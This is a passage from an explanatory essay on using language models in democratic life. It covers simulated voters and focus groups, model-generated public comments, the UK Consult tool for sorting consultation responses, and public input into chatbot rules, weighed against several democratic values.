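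A more useful rule would depend on what evidence exists. If there is a recent survey, the chatbot should give its figures, date, population and question. When someone asks what wheelchair users want, it should describe the main views among them, and how many people hold each if anyone has measured that, without presenting one view as the group's. If nobody has surveyed the town, it should tell the newcomer so. It could still describe what happened in other towns, provided it makes clear that the evidence comes from there.

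An operator that offers simulated figures anyway should give readers a way to judge them. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends publishing each group's sample size and a measure of how accurately the system assigned people to demographic groups.

The figures also shouldn't depend on who is asking. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments in which people thought chatbots that agreed with them were unbiased and chatbots that disagreed were biased, although both were equally slanted. A campaigner who asks "most people here want the street closed, don't they?" is therefore unlikely to question a yes.

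### Campaigns that consult synthetic voters

A mayoral candidate with three possible slogans might test them on a focus group, a small group of voters who discuss a topic while a researcher observes. Recruiting real people takes weeks, while simulating a group with a language model takes hours. Some companies also offer simulated polls. *Exact Synthetic Populations for Scalable Societal and Market Modeling* (2025) describes Pollitics, a polling platform whose developers say it replaces human survey panels. They report results close to human polls on broad questions that aren't time-sensitive, but much of what a campaign wants to know is specific or time-sensitive.

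Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026), in *Fake Plastic Voters*, propose rules for when a political party may use simulated focus groups. The rules depend first on the group's purpose. If the candidate wants to learn how residents make sense of the street together, and what they come to treat as common sense, she needs real people, whatever the level of risk. Simulated participants tend to be agreeable, drift away from their assigned characters and suppress minority views, so they can't show how a real argument would unfold. A simulation is better suited to comparing slogans, but it needs more evidence behind it when a mistake would be more serious.

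| What the campaign does with the result | The least it should rely on |
|---|---|
| Brainstorms internally | Simulated voters, even ones based on nothing but a prompt |
| Makes limited and fairly reversible choices, such as scheduling | Simulated voters built from real data, with corrections from real people |
| Buys advertising or targets particular voters | Simulations that real people have helped correct, plus live groups or experiments before anything runs |

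Novelli and colleagues illustrate the rules with an imaginary party that has three messages, A, B and C. Simulated swing voters like A best and B second, and show little interest in C. The party then holds three live groups, where B gets the strongest emotional response and people doubt A for reasons the simulation missed. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, rewrites it and tests it on a final live group before buying advertising.

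The example, meant to show the rules working, also exposes a weakness in them. The party uses the first simulation only to narrow its options, so under the rules this step counts as almost free of risk. The live groups then contradict the simulation's ranking of A and B, but nobody goes back to C. If C was the best message, the party will never find out. Because dropping an option is itself a decision, a careful campaign would test at least one rejected message with real voters.

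*Marginal Moments*, an experiment by the polling company Ipsos during the 2024 UK general election, shows how easily simulated voters can mislead. After receiving statements from local candidates, four out of five of its AI personas preferred a candidate from a party they hadn't previously preferred, an implausibly large shift for real voters. Ipsos cautioned that its personas couldn't fully replicate human decisions and were likely to be most useful in early creative work.

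Novelli and colleagues also worry that party factions, which already leak focus-group findings that suit them, could run cheap simulations repeatedly until they got the result they wanted. They suggest that one team should commission a simulation and another should interpret it, with an outside audit when the stakes are high. They would ban some uses, such as simulating a rival's supporters to design attacks on them or working out how to discourage particular groups from voting.

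Over several elections, staff who rarely hold real groups may also lose the ability to tell polite agreement from enthusiasm, or to notice when a silence matters. They may then lack these skills when an unexpected crisis makes simulations useless. Novelli and colleagues concede that a party with no tradition of such research has less to lose, and that for it cheap simulations might be better than nothing. The scheme is a proposal, and they don't report any campaign that has tried it.

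A candidate can guess what voters think without anyone's permission. If she uses a simulation to do so, it needs some evidential authority, but a poor simulation mostly hurts her. This changes when she uses it to tell a rally that she has listened to residents. Porter (2026) writes in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, an article in a magazine for campaign professionals, that "no voter actually gave" the answer. Novelli and colleagues would never let a party present simulated findings to outsiders as public opinion.

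Even a candidate who never mentions her simulation in public may let it replace conversations in which voters could surprise her. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the communication scholar Jennifer Stromer-Galley describes politicians who ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer back to the public. Since political leaders influence which issues people think about, she fears that this would create a shared reality with "artificiality" at its core. If the candidate's simulated residents care only about parking, she will talk about parking, journalists will report on it, and next year's survey may well find that real residents care about parking.

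Karpas points out that focus groups with real people have never captured public opinion perfectly either. But a real participant can refuse to discuss the slogans and complain about the lack of benches instead. The candidate may then learn that she has been asking the wrong question.

### Comments on government rules

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it has to invite public comments, which can change the law. Spangher and colleagues matched comments in their DOCKET collection to provisions that agencies added to their final rules. In 26% of these matches, the agency took wording directly from the comment. At least seven agencies report using AI to help analyse comments.

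Spangher and colleagues tested how well models stand in for commenters by asking five models how they would change 558 proposed rules and comparing their claims with those in real comments. Only about 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched something a person had argued. Most of the rest made new points about topics that people had raised. The models were far better at imitating style, with about 65% to 80% of their stylistic features matching those of real comments.

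An agency might welcome a legal argument from a model if everyone else had missed it. But the agency would learn nothing from the argument about what the public thinks, because it is only evidence of what the model can come up with.

The models' claims also agreed with some groups more than others. When a claim by Llama-3.3-70B addressed the same point as a real comment, it agreed with government bodies 47% of the time and with labour unions 26%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, whose claims agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Spangher and colleagues caution that unions' positions are also unpopular with other human commenters. All five models are now old. Another model judged whether the claims matched, though its judgments agreed fairly well with human checks.

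Telling a model whom to speak for made surprisingly little difference. When the models wrote as labour unions, they took different positions but kept making procedural and economic arguments. In the benchmark, three quarters of real unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The GPT models' agreement with real union comments changed by a few points at most.

Giving GPT-5 information helped more than giving it instructions. About 18% of its claims matched a real one when it had no special help, 20% when it wrote as seven different kinds of commenter, and 25% when it received facts that people had cited in comments on other rules. In the town, an official who tells a model to "write as a wheelchair user" will probably get a convincing tone and a general remark about access, but will have to ask someone who uses the kerbs to learn which one is too high.

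A generated comment can therefore be useful to an agency as a list of possible objections to look into. It has standing as a union's comment only if the union has adopted it, and then the union's approval matters more than how the text was produced. An agency that generated "the unions' response" and counted it as consultation would repeat the mistake of the Nigerian forest programme, whose organisers treated a few typical villagers as if they spoke for their communities.

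### Sorting a real consultation

Analysing comments people have actually sent is a more modest task. The UK government built a tool called Consult for this and first tried it on a Scottish consultation about regulating procedures such as botox and lip fillers. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* reports responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations between December 2024 and February 2025. Consult identified themes and sorted the responses into them, and officials checked the work.

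BBC's *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported that officials found the results "nearly identical" to those of people who did the same task. Digital Government Hub's *Consult Evaluation* gives an F1 score of 0.76 for this comparison. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. If human reviewers and the tool each attach 100 theme labels to the same set of responses, a score of 0.76 means that 76 labels match, while the tool has missed 24 and added 24 that the reviewers didn't use. Reviewers also make mistakes, so some of these differences may not be errors by the tool.

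The evaluation also found that the tool's errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes. This is good evidence that a minister can use the tool to learn which concerns were most common. It doesn't show that the tool would pick up the firefighter's letter about the lane behind the church, which is the only one of its kind, because the tool could miss a theme that appeared in 3 of 2,207 responses without changing the ranking of the main themes.

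Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, told DIGIT, a technology news site, that the government was "confident that we have heard the strong views expressed by respondents". The tests support a narrower claim, because a theme's ranking shows how many people raised it, not how strongly they felt. "Heard" also suggests that someone read the responses. The UK government announced in 2025 that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing every response individually. They would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard.

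That could be a reasonable trade for a consultation with 100,000 responses, which officials might otherwise skim or take a year to read. The tool has earned a fair amount of evidential authority about common themes. It doesn't need representative standing, because the respondents speak for themselves and the government decides. But officials can search a dashboard only for things they think of, so they should also read the responses that fit none of the themes.

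### Public input on how chatbots behave

AI companies also consult people about their products. Lazar and Manuali describe a varied set of projects from the time of OpenAI's 2023 programme. In one, participants discussed policies for AI on an online platform and voted on one another's statements. Software picked out the statements that caused the least disagreement, and a model turned them into draft policies. Organisers and experts chose and revised the drafts, participants gave reasons for and against them, and then the public voted. In another, run by the news organisation Rappler, an AI moderator questioned focus groups and proposed policies for them to vote on.

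In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, also from 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting rules. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. The participants had real influence, but Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

OpenAI continued with a similar approach while preparing a new version of the Model Spec, running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It said the studies weren't "reflecting broad perspectives yet" but had directly informed some changes.

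In a 2025 exercise, OpenAI had participants rank four possible answers to each prompt. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could find places where its rules and people's preferences differed. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's ranking depends partly on which model is used, because the Model Spec leaves a lot unsaid. It also acknowledges that the model had learned from data on human preferences, so any agreement with the participants might come from that training rather than from the written rules.

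The companies treated public input as evidence and kept the authority to decide, roughly as any firm does with market research. This is acceptable if they describe it accurately. A company could say "We asked 1,000 people and changed three rules", but saying "the public wrote these rules" would falsely claim that the public had authorised them.

It's hard to see who could give this authority. The people a chatbot affects live under many governments and have never elected anyone to regulate how it behaves. OpenAI also gives a good reason for modesty about its own role. If it trained its models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI already does some of this when it chooses the rules and decides which public comments to act on.

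A company could partly bind itself without giving up control by promising beforehand either to adopt any change that a large majority of a randomly chosen panel supports or to publish its reasons for refusing by a fixed date. Participants could then check what happened to each proposal. The company should also promise to let the panel choose some of the questions, since Farrell's complaint was that such exercises avoid the decisions that matter most to a company's profits.

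### How far into government the tools should go

Lazar and Manuali judge these tools by six things that democracy is good for. They value three of them for their own sake:

- **Equality:** everyone has an equal right to contribute to the procedure that ultimately controls political power.
- **Authorisation:** people give power to those who act for them and can hold them to account.
- **Participation:** taking part in political life is itself part of living well.

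The other three are useful results:

- **Conciliation:** people with opposing interests find compromises, and the losers have a reason to accept defeat.
- **Transformation:** people change their views by dealing with one another.
- **Collective intelligence:** a group that pools what its members know makes better decisions.

Lazar and Manuali then consider four uses for a language model. They think summarising could serve all six values by letting a government take in far more of what people tell it, but only if the summaries are accurate. They are less enthusiastic about models that combine opinions into a new statement, because they think politics already has enough proposals and that a statement may please everybody only because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement.

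They are most doubtful about models that represent individual voters, partly because people who leave politics to a delegate are less likely to come up with original ideas. They find AI moderators fairly harmless but not very important, because in democracies people willing to spend a weekend deliberating are scarcer than moderators.

For these reasons they would confine models to the public discussion around formal decisions. There, a model could translate a parking plan for a resident who struggles with English, simplify it, or help her find the part about her street. The discussion platforms from 2023 could also be useful there for learning what others think, as long as nobody treats the result as settling anything.

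Enríquez and colleagues accept this limit but are more hopeful about what the tools can do within it. They describe a choice between serious discussion for a few people and superficial participation for many. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members, while thousands can comment on a proposed rule without answering each other. AI could narrow the gap by prompting people to reflect, grouping what they write and keeping discussions civil, all at little extra cost per person. They cite a study in which a chatbot made extreme positions less common by asking people to explain their views, without offering new information.

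The disagreement is largely about what keeps people from deliberating now. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town meetings exclude shift workers, working parents and people who don't speak the language well. Lazar and Manuali point to people who could attend but don't want to. Cheap online discussion would help the first group, but probably not the second.

Lazar and Manuali also suspect that successful deliberation depends on people meeting in person. They note that participants in the experiments mostly discussed matters that didn't directly concern them, on which compromise is easy. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that well-designed online discussions can match those held in person. A convincing test would recruit people with something to lose, such as the baker and the campaigners for full closure, and compare an online discussion with a meeting in the town hall.

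In *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, the philosopher Bernard Reber (2025) complains of an "engineers' democracy" that offers better surveys when citizens need tools for deliberating. His own project would use models to translate, summarise and help people put their proposals into words. One possible use it lists is a platform where citizens help identify the key issues in a bill, which would bring the software quite close to formal lawmaking.

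Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers agreement among things people have written from AI that generates a statement for them to agree on. They prefer discovery because it leaves the thinking to people, which would favour Polis over the Habermas Machine. But discovery can produce bland statements too. If one resident writes "The street should be safer" and everyone agrees, software that looks for the widest agreement will select that sentence.

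The line between formal decisions and public discussion is also less clear than it sounds, as Lazar and Manuali acknowledge. Consult doesn't vote or draft laws, and they accept that models could eventually do this kind of summarising well. But Consult's themes go to officials preparing legislation. If those officials read only the themes, an objection the tool missed can't influence the law, even though people make every formal decision.
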